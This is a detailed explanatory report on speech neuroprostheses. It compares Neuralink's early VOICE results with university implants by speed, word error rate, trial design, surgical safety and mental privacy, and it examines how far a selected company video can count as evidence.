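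In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025) took a different approach with Ann, the woman in San Francisco who had a stroke and now has a grid on the surface of her brain. They trained a network that produces output while it is still receiving input. In a university release by Ellery, Gopala Anumanchipalli, who co-led the study, compared it to the speech recognition in Alexa and Siri. The network processes brain activity in 80-millisecond steps and produces a voice based on recordings from before Ann's stroke. ScienceAlert describes the result as eight times faster than other methods.

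Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* gives the delay as less than 80 milliseconds, but that seems to be the length of one processing step rather than the full wait. The same article reports that Ann heard herself within about a second. That is much slower than Harrell's direct system, but well short of the few seconds' delay that Littlejohn and colleagues write disrupts conversation. Hearing the voice so soon gave Ann a stronger sense of embodiment, the feeling that the speech was coming from her.

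Reporters disagreed about what Ann was doing, much as they later did about Terry. ScienceAlert writes that she only had to think the sentences. The more reliable account is Scimex's *Device translates nonverbal woman's thoughts into speech in real time*, which carries the journal publisher's release and describes silent attempts to speak.

Ann used the streaming voice live, but Littlejohn and colleagues showed only in later analysis that the software could detect on its own when she was speaking and decode continuously. They also tested the method on recordings from individual cells, which is encouraging for Neuralink because its threads record such signals.

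### The November 2026 results from UC Davis

In mid-November, The Straits Times reported new results from the UC Davis group, before a neuroscience conference in Washington. The researchers said direct synthesis now gave a 46-year-old man with ALS "real communication" with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis raised the intelligibility of his words to 94 per cent. A 58-year-old woman with ALS, a trained singer known in the study as T21, sang a musical scale through the system and cried with joy.

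The 94 per cent figure is the most important and needs the most caution. It came from later analysis, presumably of stored brain recordings with improved software. Outside experts said the researchers still needed to test the system in real time. It could perform worse live, because software that works on stored data may be too slow for conversation or may depend on later parts of the recording. It could also perform better, because a speaker who hears a poor vowel can correct the next one. The man may not be Harrell, so the rise from about 60 per cent could reflect a different speaker as well as better software.

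If the 94 per cent figure holds up, it would remove the main objection to direct synthesis. Listeners would miss about one word in 17, close to the error rate Neuralink reported in October, although Neuralink's rate measures whether the decoded words match the intended ones rather than what people hear.

The singer's scale was apparently live, given her reaction. A scale requires control of more pitches than Harrell's three-note melodies do. It doesn't require clear consonants, so it is weak evidence of whether strangers would understand her in conversation, but it may matter more to a singer than the 94 per cent.

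### Whether the words are the speaker's own

A language model can change a speaker's wording, but the speaker can correct the changes if the system shows the text before saying it aloud. A speaker who reads and approves a sentence has made it their own, as a manager does by signing a letter an assistant drafted. If Terry approved "I love you" before his wife heard it, there is no serious doubt that the words were his, however much the software helped.

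Terry can approve the text on a screen, but he and his wife both hear its tone for the first time when the loudspeaker plays it. The risk is small with "I love you", but emphasis can change the meaning of other sentences. The UC Davis team tested emphasis with "I never said she stole my money", which has seven meanings depending on which word the speaker stresses. Stressing "I" may imply that someone else said it, and stressing "stole" may imply that she borrowed the money. A voice clone that receives only the text may stress the wrong word and make the sentence sound like an accusation when the speaker meant to defend someone.

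When the chatbot Grok drafts a whole reply and Brad Smith accepts it, the opinion may be his, but the wording, and perhaps the joke, came from Grok. This can be a sensible trade for someone who types as slowly as he does. But friends may take the wording as a sign of his mood or wit, so it seems fair to tell them when he is using Grok.

The main advantage of the text-first design is that listeners can understand the speech. The voice clone pronounces every word clearly, the user can catch mistakes before anyone hears them, and the same text can go into an email. Engineers can also replace the clone with a better one without collecting new brain recordings. For a call to a pharmacy or an instruction to a carer, a correct sentence after five seconds is more useful than an immediate one with missing words.

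The best case against waiting for a full sentence before voicing it comes from ordinary conversation. People interrupt, murmur agreement, laugh, and change course when they see the other person's face. Someone who has to finish a sentence before the first word is heard can do very little of this, and Spero Koulouras's complaint about jokes at family gatherings would still apply. In NASW's *Scientists gave a man with ALS his voice back*, Wairagkar says "it's how we say something that matters". A speaker who hears each sound immediately can also adjust the next, as people normally do. The 2026 review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes this feedback as a loop between action and perception that the implant restores.

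Direct synthesis also makes a different kind of mistake. With no language model to override the signals, it is less likely to turn a man's "I love Lou" into "I love you". It might produce a blurred "Loo" or "Woo" instead, but his family would know that something had gone wrong and could probably guess that he meant the dog. The same review reports that the UC Davis system largely stays silent when the user coughs or other people talk nearby, which is important because nobody checks the output before it is spoken.

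On the live results published so far, decoding to text first is the better choice for most of what Terry needs to say, and Neuralink was reasonable to start there. Both designs can use the same electrodes, so Neuralink could change the design later, and a future system could combine the two. It could decode the words as text, separately decode how loudly the person means to say them, and set the voice clone's volume to match. Srinivasan, Wairagkar and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, found that the speech motor area carries information about loudness, so the signal needed to decode at least that part of tone is present.

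## Speed and accuracy compared with other speech implants

Neuralink's October figures of 75 words a minute and a word error rate of 5.8 per cent came from one participant in the first week of use. University teams had already published speeds and error rates for their own implants, but they tested different people on different tasks, so ranking the implants by these figures alone can be misleading.

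### What the numbers measure

English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. A speech implant's measured speed depends a lot on when the timing stops. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes the 2024 version of Casey Harrell's system, in which a sentence ended when he selected a button with his eyes or had not tried to speak for six seconds. At 75 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes eight seconds. Including six seconds of silence in the time lowers the speed to 43 words a minute.

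Vocabulary size is the number of different words the decoder can output. A short list makes decoding easier because the software has fewer words to confuse, but it leaves out things people want to say. Alex Silva, who helped build a text decoder at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says his team's 1,024-word list covers over 85 per cent of conversational English. If each word has an 85 per cent chance of being on the list, a ten-word sentence has only about a 20 per cent chance of being fully covered.

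As a formula, the word error rate (WER) is:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words and *N* the number of words in the intended sentence. The error counts use the smallest set of changes that would correct the output.

Word error rate (WER) counts every error equally, so a sentence with a lower WER can be more misleading than one with a higher WER. If a man wants to say "Please ask the nurse to bring my blue blanket upstairs" and the decoder produces "Please ask the nurse to bring me my new blanket", it has inserted "me", replaced "blue" with "new" and dropped "upstairs". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30 per cent, but the nurse will probably still understand that he wants a blanket. If he wants to say "Do not give me any more of that medicine tonight" and the decoder drops only "not",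 the WER is 10 per cent, but the nurse hears the opposite of what he meant. Huxiu's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Neuralink's figures, argues for this reason that hospitals should look at the average and also at errors in critical words, such as those about chest pain, trouble breathing or refusing a treatment.

To see what an error rate means for whole sentences, assume that each word is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that a sentence of *n* words contains no error is then:

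P(no error) = (1 − WER)ⁿ

If word errors were independent, a system with a word error rate (WER) of 5.8 per cent would get every word right in 0.942¹⁰, or about 55 per cent, of ten-word sentences. At the Stanford group's 2023 WER of 23.8 per cent, the share would be 0.762¹⁰, or about 7 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, because one misread sound can spoil two neighbouring words and a lapse of effort can spoil a whole sentence. The true share of perfect sentences is therefore usually somewhat higher than these estimates, but the gap between the two systems would remain large.

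According to Harrell's team, automatic speech recognition, such as dictation on a phone, gets about 5 per cent of words wrong, and able-bodied people reading a paragraph aloud get 1 to 2 per cent wrong. The error rate for Neuralink's participant was therefore close to that of phone dictation.

### Neuralink's October figures

Neuralink released the numbers in a social media post on 28 October 2026, according to IT Home. Nader Pouratian of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center also presented the data at the 2026 annual meeting of NEALS, a network of ALS research clinics. Syfrah, a site that reproduces the trial's registry entry, lists him as the principal investigator. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so the low error rate did not come from a short word list.

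Neuralink did not say whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak. If it came from the participant's best few sentences, the usual speed could be much lower. The company also did not say whether the participant was copying sentences from a screen or speaking freely, or whether the participant was attempting to speak or using inner speech. Huxiu describes users as trying to speak, but seems to be explaining speech implants in general.

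The number of test sentences is also missing, which matters because early tests are often short and their error rates imprecise. On Harrell's second day of use, his system had a WER of 9.8 per cent with the 125,000-word vocabulary, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.1 to 16.0 per cent. If Neuralink's test was about as short, the participant's long-run error rate could easily be half or double the published figure.

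The phrase "first week" is ambiguous, because IT Home's headline says the first week after implantation while its text says the first week of use. The text is more likely to be right, because surgeons usually let patients recover before testing begins. Harrell, for example, first used his system 25 days after surgery.

If Neuralink's 75 words a minute is an average over a reasonable number of new sentences, no earlier participant is known to have done as well so soon. Harrell's word error rate was 9.8 per cent after he had provided about two hours of training data, and it fell to 2.7 per cent within 16 hours of use. Neuralink's participant falls between those two points, at a much higher speed than Harrell reached in that first study. The Stanford group first tested its system 113 days after surgery and needed 16.8 hours of training data to reach a word error rate of 23.8 per cent.

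### University results from 2023 to 2026

In 2021 the best speech implant had a vocabulary of only 50 words. Its user, a man known as Pancho who had been paralysed by a stroke, was the first person with paralysis to have whole words decoded from his speech signals, according to UCSF's *How Artificial Intelligence Gave a Paralyzed Woman Her Voice Back* (2023). Also in 2021, BrainGate researchers turned another man's imagined handwriting into text at 18 words a minute.

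Stanford and UCSF teams both reported much faster systems on 23 August 2023. Stanford's participant was T12, whom Brown University names as Pat Bennett. UCSF's participant, Ann, had a grid of 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain. She reached nearly 80 words a minute with the implant, compared with 14 on her usual device, which she controlled with small head movements. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implanted devices by Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), gives her median speed as 78.

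Harrell's first results followed in 2024. His decoder was slower than either of the 2023 systems but made about a tenth as many errors.

| Team and year | Participant | Words per minute | Vocabulary | WER | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Pat Bennett, ALS | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% | After 16.8 hours of training data |
| UCSF, 2023 | Ann, stroke | 78 | 1,024 | About 25% | After 17.7 hours of training data |
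| UC Davis, 2024 | Casey Harrell, ALS | 32 | 125,000 | 2.5% | Over eight months after surgery |
| UC Davis, 2026 | Casey Harrell, ALS | 56, in home use | 125,000 | Under 1%, in structured tests | Nearly two years of use |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Unnamed, ALS | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% | First week of use |

High speed is worth little if most sentences contain a mistake. Imagine that a user has to repeat every ten-word sentence until it comes out perfectly. If errors are independent, the rate at which correct words get through is roughly:

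useful speed ≈ *r* × (1 − WER)¹⁰

where *r* is the speed in words per minute. Both of the 2023 systems would manage only about four words a minute. Harrell's 2024 system would manage about 25, despite having the lowest raw speed in the table, and Neuralink's would manage about 41. This is too harsh on all of them, because people ignore small mistakes and can often fix one word without repeating the rest. But it explains why researchers were so pleased with a system that ran at 32 words a minute. Harrell's alternatives were slower still. Without the implant, he communicated about seven correct words a minute to expert listeners and about six with a mouse that he moved with his head.

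### Why the rows are not directly comparable

A user's speed depends partly on how fast they try to talk. Harrell's 32 words a minute in 2024 was his own pace. He later averaged 56 with the same electrodes, and Sergey Stavisky credits the newer system with "keeping up as he attempts to speak faster". A participant who lost clear speech recently, or who still has strong breathing muscles, might go faster than one who has struggled to talk for years. Neuralink's 75 words a minute may therefore depend as much on its participant as on its threads.

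The teams also summarized their results differently. UCSF reported medians, which a few very bad blocks of sentences would barely change. The Davis team divided the total errors in a session by the total number of words, so every bad sentence raised the error rate.

The task matters more. The university teams' headline error rates come from copy tasks. In a free conversation, researchers often don't know exactly what the person is trying to say. Harrell's team worked out what he had meant by various methods, including asking him afterwards, and could do so for 925 sentences. On those, the WER was 3.7 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for copying. (The paper's abstract gives 97.5 per cent accuracy for conversation, but its results section makes clear that this was the copying figure.)

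Even 3.7 per cent may be too low. Harrell marked only 52.9 per cent of all his conversational sentences as fully correct. If those sentences averaged about 11 words, as his did in the later study, a WER of 3.7 per cent would leave about 66 per cent of them fully correct with independent errors, and more with clustered errors. The 3.7 per cent figure comes from 925 sentences, about 4 per cent of the total. These were probably easier to decode than the rest, because it is easier to establish what someone meant when the computer got most of it right.

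*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* reports a median character error rate of 6.13 per cent for the man who silently spelled with code words. This is not directly comparable with Neuralink's 5.8 per cent, which is the share of wrong words. If character errors were independent, about 27 per cent of five-letter words would contain at least one. The true figure was probably lower, because the language model favoured whole words.

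Results in different languages are also hard to compare. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that a Mandarin system got 73.1 per cent of characters right at 49.7 characters a minute. Without its language model, it got 61.5 per cent right. Each Mandarin character represents one syllable, and many words have two syllables, so the system's speed in words per minute would be lower.

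Decoding software has also improved since 2023. Newer decoders make fewer errors on Bennett's old recordings, so her electrodes allowed an error rate below 23.8 per cent. Neuralink's team had more electrodes than the Stanford group and could also use three years of methods published since then.

Each row describes one person. Mavrych and colleagues warn that such results are proof of concept and do not predict how a typical patient would do. Their review gives the range of accuracy in people with ALS as 62 to 97.5 per cent, but the 62 is almost certainly Stanford's speed in words per minute, since its accuracy with the large vocabulary was 76.2 per cent.

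### Casey Harrell's use at home

The strongest evidence that a speech implant can be useful in ordinary life comes from Harrell's use of one at home. In June 2026 the Davis team published a study in *Nature Medicine* covering nearly two years of that use. He had communicated 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. At that speed, two million words take about 600 of his 3,800 hours with the system, so he presumably spent most of the rest listening, reading and using the computer.

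In the 2024 study, a researcher had to connect and start the system each time. That limits what a good error rate is worth, since a person can't schedule every conversation around a laboratory's staff. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), from the US health agency that helped pay for the work, explains that researchers set up the system two to four times a week for the first 280 days. They then taught Harrell's caregivers to do it. His use rose sharply. He had logged about 250 hours in the first eight months or so, which leaves roughly 3,500 for the remaining 14 months, or about eight hours a day. (Huxiu gives the whole period as 19 months, but NIH says almost 23.)

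Coverage of the study has focused on its 99 per cent accuracy, which comes from structured tests. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that Harrell rated 92 per cent of his sentences in home use as accurate or mostly correct. But according to NIH, he rated 79 per cent that way and was able to correct another 13 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent is nearly 15,000 sentences, or about 20 a day.

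In the 2024 study, he had rated 85 per cent of his conversational sentences as correct or mostly correct. The share fell to 79 per cent even though his test scores improved. The two studies may have counted corrected sentences differently. He was also talking faster, for longer and about whatever came up, with no researcher there to notice a problem. A user can score very well on a copy task and still get a fair number of badly decoded sentences at home, and Neuralink's 5.8 per cent may well have come from a copy task.

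The most useful result may be that decoding stayed accurate through hours of use each day without a long daily recalibration, according to Harrell and Card. Harrell calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he needed to control a cursor before he could work independently. He now works full time, according to Constantin. Neuralink started with cursor control and should be well placed to combine it with speech decoding.

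### Paradromics' first speaker

On 14 September 2026, Paradromics announced an encouraging demonstration but gave no figures for its speed or accuracy. The company's first volunteer is a Michigan woman in her sixties with a progressive motor neuron disease. Her husband can often understand her own speech, but most other people struggle to.

The Paradromics participant's first sentence in her own words was "Okay, I have a lot to say", which the system decoded without an error. When a surgeon on the study asked what she would tell someone considering the operation, she gave a 20-word answer beginning "Don't be afraid", and Paradromics says the system decoded every word correctly. She also asked her grandchildren questions during a phone call.

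Those two answers contain 27 words and no errors, but they are weak evidence of her average accuracy because a company naturally picks its best sentences for an announcement. They would be useful evidence if they were a random sample, since a decoder with a WER of 23.8 per cent would produce 27 correct words in a row less than once in a thousand tries, while one with a WER of 5.8 per cent would do it about one time in five. Paradromics also didn't give a vocabulary size.

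Paradromics' demonstration was better than Neuralink's in that open questions and a phone call are harder to prepare for than "I love you". Paradromics also stated plainly that its volunteer had moved beyond copying. It reported finding distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in her recordings, which Neuralink has not reported for Terry. But those patterns don't show that she could hold a conversation in inner speech, and her free sentences may all have come from attempted speech.

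### Who was first

Neuralink's September demonstration of mental speech becoming words was not its first, since the company had released Kenneth Shock's in March. Darth Sahara's headline in September wrongly said that Neuralink had shown this "for the first time".

Who first decoded inner speech depends on how much speech counts. In 2021, researchers had a computer play its attempts at single words in real time while a volunteer imagined saying them. In 2024, Wandelt and colleagues identified internally spoken words in real time from a list of eight. Kunz and colleagues, who published in 2025, have the best claim to being first with whole sentences and a large vocabulary. Neuralink has no claim to any of these firsts, and Terry may not have been using inner speech at all.

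Stanford's system for Bennett was the first with a large vocabulary. In August 2023 it had 125,000 words, more than twice as many as an average college-educated adult knows, according to Scientific American. The same article credits Ann's system, published the same day, with a potential 30,000 words, though UCSF's speed and accuracy figures come from a 1,024-word list. Huxiu notes that Ann's 78 words a minute is slightly faster than Neuralink's 75. Neuralink can reasonably claim the best published combination of speed and accuracy, because no other team in the table has reported more than 70 words a minute with fewer than one word in ten wrong.

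Wireless speech implants long predate both companies' devices. The volunteer with locked-in syndrome who produced vowels in 2009 used one. The earliest wireless demonstration of words and sentences in these accounts is Neuralink's with Shock, about six months before Paradromics' announcement. Paradromics has a good case for the first clearly documented free conversation through a fully implanted device. Shock may also have chosen his own words, but Neuralink's films don't make clear whether he did.

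Harrell holds the record for daily use of a speech implant. According to Nature Asia, people in a few earlier cases had used implants independently at home, but never for speech. The limit to speech matters because the woman with ALS whose surface grid lasted more than seven years had relied on hers at home long before him, and Neuralink's cursor users have had theirs since 2024. Harrell still needs a caregiver to connect the cables each time. A wireless implant should remove that step, so if Terry's decoder stays accurate, he could start using his implant to speak without anyone's help, which Harrell cannot do.

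## What a company video proves and what the trial will measure

Neuralink has released its speech results through films, social media posts and a talk at a medical conference. Results from VOICE, the trial that Terry joined, are due by late 2029.

A demonstration proves that something happened at least once. Twenty years ago, one genuine film of a silent man producing a sentence would have shown that speech implants were possible. By September 2026 that was already established, and the open question was how well Neuralink's system worked on an ordinary day. Viewers can't judge that from a film, because they see only the moment the company chose to release.

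A conference report adds numbers and lets specialists question the researchers, but the organisers usually review only a short summary. Neuralink's list of updates files its October data under the journal *Muscle & Nerve*, but the entry is probably the summary of the conference talk rather than a full paper, since IT Home wrote a week later that the company had not yet published a peer-reviewed paper.

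In a peer-reviewed case study, researchers describe their methods and results in enough detail for outside scientists to find problems. For example, the study of Casey Harrell's home use, which NIH describes as part of a continuing safety and feasibility trial, reported results from both daily life and structured tests, so readers know that he did worse in daily life. But a case study covers one person and often addresses a question other than the trial's main one. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* came out of a trial whose stated goals include counting adverse events (medical problems that arise during a study), but the paper states that its data support no conclusions about the trial's primary outcomes.

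In a trial, researchers fix the question in advance and report results for everyone who took part, so they can't drop the people who did badly. Synchron, a company that threads its implant through blood vessels, has completed a trial about the size of VOICE. All six participants went a year without a serious device-related event affecting the brain or blood vessels, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*.

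### The clip as a test of the decoder

If errors are independent, a decoder that gets 5.8 per cent of words wrong, the rate Neuralink announced in October, has an 84 per cent chance (0.942³) of getting all three words of "I love you" right. One that gets 23.8 per cent wrong, like Stanford's in 2023, has a 44 per cent chance (0.762³). One success is therefore only 1.9 times as likely at the lower error rate. A viewer who initially thought Terry's decoder equally likely to have either rate should end up about 65 per cent confident that it has the lower one.

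Even this assumes that Terry tried once and that Neuralink would have released a failure. Suppose instead that the team was willing to film up to *k* attempts and release one that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of getting a usable clip is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With five attempts, this is more than 99.9 per cent for the good decoder and about 95 per cent for the mediocre one. The viewer should then be 51 per cent confident that the decoder is the good one, barely more than at the start.

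The phrase itself weakens the evidence further, because a language model rates "I love you" as a likely phrase and would help both decoders produce it. If the engineers had limited the output to a list of ten phrases, random guessing would have a 41 per cent chance of producing the right one at least once in five tries. There is no sign they did this, but the clip can't rule it out.

Better evidence would take only a little longer to film. An unselected run of fifteen correct words would be about 24 times as likely with the good decoder as with the mediocre one.

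The number of failed attempts is the most important thing missing from the footage. If Terry approves each sentence on a screen before the computer reads it aloud, viewers would not hear the failed attempts. Even an unedited film could then make a decoder that often failed look perfect, unless it also showed the screen.

Viewers also don't know whether Terry and the engineers had agreed on the phrase beforehand. Neuralink's caption, "A beautiful surprise", suggests that his wife wasn't expecting it, but the engineers may have been. A cut could also hide the delay, whether it was three seconds or thirty. A more useful film would be one continuous shot, with a clock and the screen in view, of Terry's wife asking him something the engineers hadn't heard before.

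The clip is still good evidence for a modest claim, that Terry's implant, decoder and voice clone worked together at least once.

### Who can join VOICE and what it measures

Neuralink's registry entry limits VOICE to about six people aged 22 to 75, at one hospital in Dallas. Participants must have severe speech impairment and limited use of their arms, caused by ALS, a stroke, a spinal cord injury or primary lateral sclerosis (a disease related to ALS that usually progresses more slowly). They also need a life expectancy of at least a year, a stable caregiver and enough English to communicate.

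The trial excludes people with a psychiatric disorder, a weakened immune system, severe obesity, or poorly controlled epilepsy or diabetes, and anyone who needs MRI scans for another condition. These precautions are sensible, but they mean participants will be healthier than many of the people who might later want the implant. VOICE also has only six places for four eligible diagnoses, so it will provide little evidence about any of them except perhaps ALS, which both Shock and Terry have.

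Everyone in the trial receives the implant, so there is no comparison group. That hardly matters for speech, because a placebo wouldn't enable a man who can't talk to produce a fluent sentence. It matters more for safety, because people with severe paralysis have many medical problems regardless of the implant, and the investigators have to judge which ones it caused. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, counted 342 adverse events among 14 people with implants and judged that 80 per cent were unrelated to the device.

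According to Syfrah's copy of the entry, the primary outcomes of VOICE are the proportions of participants who have an adverse event related to the device or to the operation within 12 months. Researchers will keep counting such events for up to 48 months. Speech comes under a secondary outcome, "preliminary efficacy of the N1 Implant", which doesn't mention speed, word error rate or a threshold for success. The full protocol may be more specific. If it isn't, Neuralink could choose how to measure speech after seeing the data, which would bring back the selection problem that weakens the clip.

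| Date | Stage of VOICE |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Start |
| October 2028 | Last 12-month visit (estimated) |
| 31 October 2029 | Deadline for reporting results |
| October 2031 | End of the study (estimated) |

The reporting deadline comes from *NCT07224256*, a page on FDAAA TrialsTracker, which monitors whether companies follow the US law on reporting trial results. The site lists VOICE as covered, but the law exempts some small feasibility trials of devices, and Neuralink might argue that VOICE is one of them. Neuralink has also said in the registry that it won't share individual participants' data, so outside researchers couldn't test new decoders on Terry's recordings the way they have with Harrell's.

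### What six participants can establish

A study of six people can reveal a common problem. Neuralink needed only one participant to discover that its threads could retract. Six people are far too few to rule out an uncommon problem. If none of *n* participants has a particular complication, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

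highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of six people has a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit. A result of no complications in VOICE, or in Synchron's trial, would therefore be compatible with a complication that affects one patient in three.

In January 2026, Neuralink said in a statement carried by Radio USA that it had recorded no serious device-related adverse events. The company had 21 participants by the end of that month, and zero events among 21 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The record is reassuring, but some participants had had their implants for only a short time, and "device-related" may leave out harm from the operation itself.

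VOICE counts minor events as well as serious ones, so its main result could look alarming even if the implant is safe. The typical BrainGate participant had two device-related events, often no more serious than skin irritation. If Neuralink reports in 2029 that five of its six participants had an adverse event, readers will need to know what the events were.

### What approval would still require

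Before a company can sell a device like this in the United States, it normally has to run a pivotal trial, a larger study designed to give the FDA its main evidence on safety and effectiveness. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start one, called LINK. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. The summary above Dent's (2026) article, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, calls LINK the company's first trial, but Neuralink has put implants in more than 30 people in earlier trials.

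LINK tests whether people can control digital devices with the implant, so success would not show that it restores speech. Silverman also warns that permission to run the trial is different from approval of the implant, and that completing the trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it. The distinction is easy to miss on Neuralink's website, where a banner says "Our pivotal trial is FDA approved".

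The FDA gave Neuralink's speech work a Breakthrough Device designation in May 2025. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but the company still has to prove that its device works. For speech, this would probably mean another pivotal trial, or at least much more speech data than six people can provide. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a benefit. A low word error rate in a copy task would be a poor main outcome if participants rarely used the system at home. Hours of daily use, or how well relatives and strangers understand the participant, would better reflect what patients want.

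### Surgery, failure and disease

BrainGate provides the best long-term safety evidence for electrodes that penetrate the brain. Rubin and colleagues followed its 14 volunteers, who had Utah arrays, for a combined 33 years. They recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, and nobody needed it removed for safety reasons. The paper rates its evidence as Class IV, the lowest grade neurologists use, largely because there was no comparison group.

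Three of the volunteers had seizures. Two had them four days after surgery, and both had earlier brain injuries. The third had a prolonged seizure more than 18 months after his operation. His doctors needed several drugs to stop it and never found the cause. He returned to the research about four months later. Another volunteer developed a blood clot in the lung after he stopped taking blood thinners to have the operation.

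Only one person needed antibiotic tablets for a skin infection, and nobody had an infection inside the skull, even though the socket passes through the scalp. About half of the device-related events involved irritation or other changes of the skin around the socket or the surgical wound. Neuralink's participants should have fewer of these because the N1 has no socket. But if an infection reached an implant under the skin, surgeons might have to remove the whole device.

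Burying the implant also makes it harder to repair. When connections failed inside one BrainGate volunteer's socket, the team reattached the wires with conductive glue, without surgery. A broken battery or radio in an N1 couldn't be repaired without surgery.

Neuralink is also still changing its surgical procedure. In June 2026 it announced that it had inserted threads through the dura without opening it, for the first time in its trials. This may make surgery safer, but it makes earlier participants' results less useful for predicting the risks to later ones.

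ALS will probably be the greatest danger to most participants. Six of the BrainGate volunteers died of their underlying disease while enrolled. Two of them had ALS and died within a year of getting the implant, according to Massachusetts General Hospital, which helped lead the trial. Only six of the volunteers had ALS, so a third of that group died before the one-year visit. At the same rate, two of VOICE's six participants would die before its main measurement, although the life-expectancy rule should lower that risk.

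### When the study or the company ends

Neuralink's registry entry lists up to four years of follow-up but does not specify who will maintain a participant's implant and decoder after that. This matters more for Terry than for someone in a drug trial, because he would lose his voice again if the software stopped working.

When BrainGate volunteers finished, surgeons removed the electrodes from five of them and only the socket from a sixth. One woman moved into a successor trial when her first was closing and took part for another two years. Three of the five electrode removals were straightforward. In the fourth, a small piece of tissue that included the surface of the brain came out with the electrodes, although the woman resumed her usual activities the next day. In the fifth, the surgeon thought it too risky to pull out the full length of two wires, and a later scan suggested that a short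 piece might remain. Removing an N1 also leaves its threads behind.

A company can fail while its implants still work. Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants for blind people, nearly went bankrupt in 2020 and stopped supporting its devices, which left hundreds of users with no reliable source of repairs. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, so it is in no obvious danger, but it could still stop supporting a model once it has a better one. Participants would be safer with a written promise of support and money set aside to pay for it.

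### Publicity before publication

Musk's announcements have drawn the same complaint since Neuralink's first human implant. When he said in February 2024 that the first participant could move a cursor by thought, a commentary in Fortune (2024) argued that outsiders should always examine medical claims before the public accepts them as fact. It called the absence of peer review "the real problem" and said this would be true whoever ran the company.

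The complaint is fair, but peer reviewers don't normally visit the patient or watch the tests, so they would have to trust Neuralink's account of what happened in Terry's living room. They could, however, insist that the company report how many sentences he tried, who chose them and which ones failed.

Early publicity can also mislead the people it is meant to help. Someone with ALS who has watched a man tell his wife he loves her may find it hard to think calmly about having brain surgery. Neuralink's notice that other participants may have different results is useful, and US rules forbid companies from promoting an unapproved device as safe or effective. But viewers can't learn from the notice how typical that moment was for Terry himself.

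Peter Konrad, an outside surgeon who chairs neurosurgery at West Virginia University's Rockefeller Neuroscience Institute, welcomed the faster progress of neural devices, according to MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game*. But he said the field was still waiting for a BCI that doesn't need "a team of engineers and experts" to customise it.

Neuralink's recent work partly supports both the worry and the hope. In October 2026, Neuralink said its engineers had visited a VOICE participant for a 72-hour "hackathon" to build new features, which not every patient could have. The same month, it reported that training on 50,000 hours of brain recordings had kept decoders working for weeks without recalibration. It scored them in bits per second, its measure of cursor control, so the result may not carry over to speech.

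There is a good case for showing results early. ALS often kills within two to five years of the first symptoms, so many people who have it now will die before the VOICE deadline in 2029. People need to hear about a trial before they can volunteer, and LINK is recruiting people with ALS now. Publication is slow even after data collection ends. Rubin and colleagues' safety figures ran to the end of 2021 and appeared in March 2023. Films also show what a table of error rates leaves out, such as how a conversation looks to the other person.

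Neuralink could release videos now and still publish a paper before its trial ends. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* appeared while its trial was still running, after the trial's safety monitoring board agreed. In the meantime, Neuralink could add a few lines to each video stating the number of attempts, who chose the words, the delay, and whether the participant approved the text first. The engineers presumably have this information already, and publishing it would not slow recruitment.

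## Whether private thoughts could be decoded too

Mental privacy is a person's control over whether others find out what they are thinking. Most people protect it by saying nothing. Silence may not be enough for someone with a speech implant, because imagining words produces a smaller version of the brain activity involved in trying to say them. VOICE won't provide much evidence about this problem, because its main results will count medical events, and a computer reading a private remark aloud probably wouldn't be counted.

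The most ordinary risk is accidental output, where the user thinks "I wish they'd go home" and the loudspeaker plays it to the guests. Another is that someone keeps recordings made for speech and searches them for something else, perhaps years later with better software. The most frightening is that someone tries to decode a person's words against their will. A safeguard against accidental output may not protect against the other two risks.

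### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined sentences, but they had told the volunteers which sentences to imagine. Private thought is unprompted, so the team also gave the volunteers tasks that people tend to do by talking to themselves, without telling the volunteers how to do them.

T12, the woman with bulbar-onset ALS, did a task in which she memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember the arrows by silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The researchers trained simple classifiers on the two seconds of brain activity before she moved, to tell apart sequences that differed in only one arrow. The classifiers did better than chance, which was 50%, for all three arrows.

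To check whether her brain was planning hand movements rather than rehearsing words, the researchers gave her a single arrow, which needs no rehearsal, and a drawing of three joined lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. She still had to move her hand, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers then told her to remember the arrows either in words or as pictures, and the arrows were easier to decode when she used words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the direction words also did better than chance while she was silently remembering.

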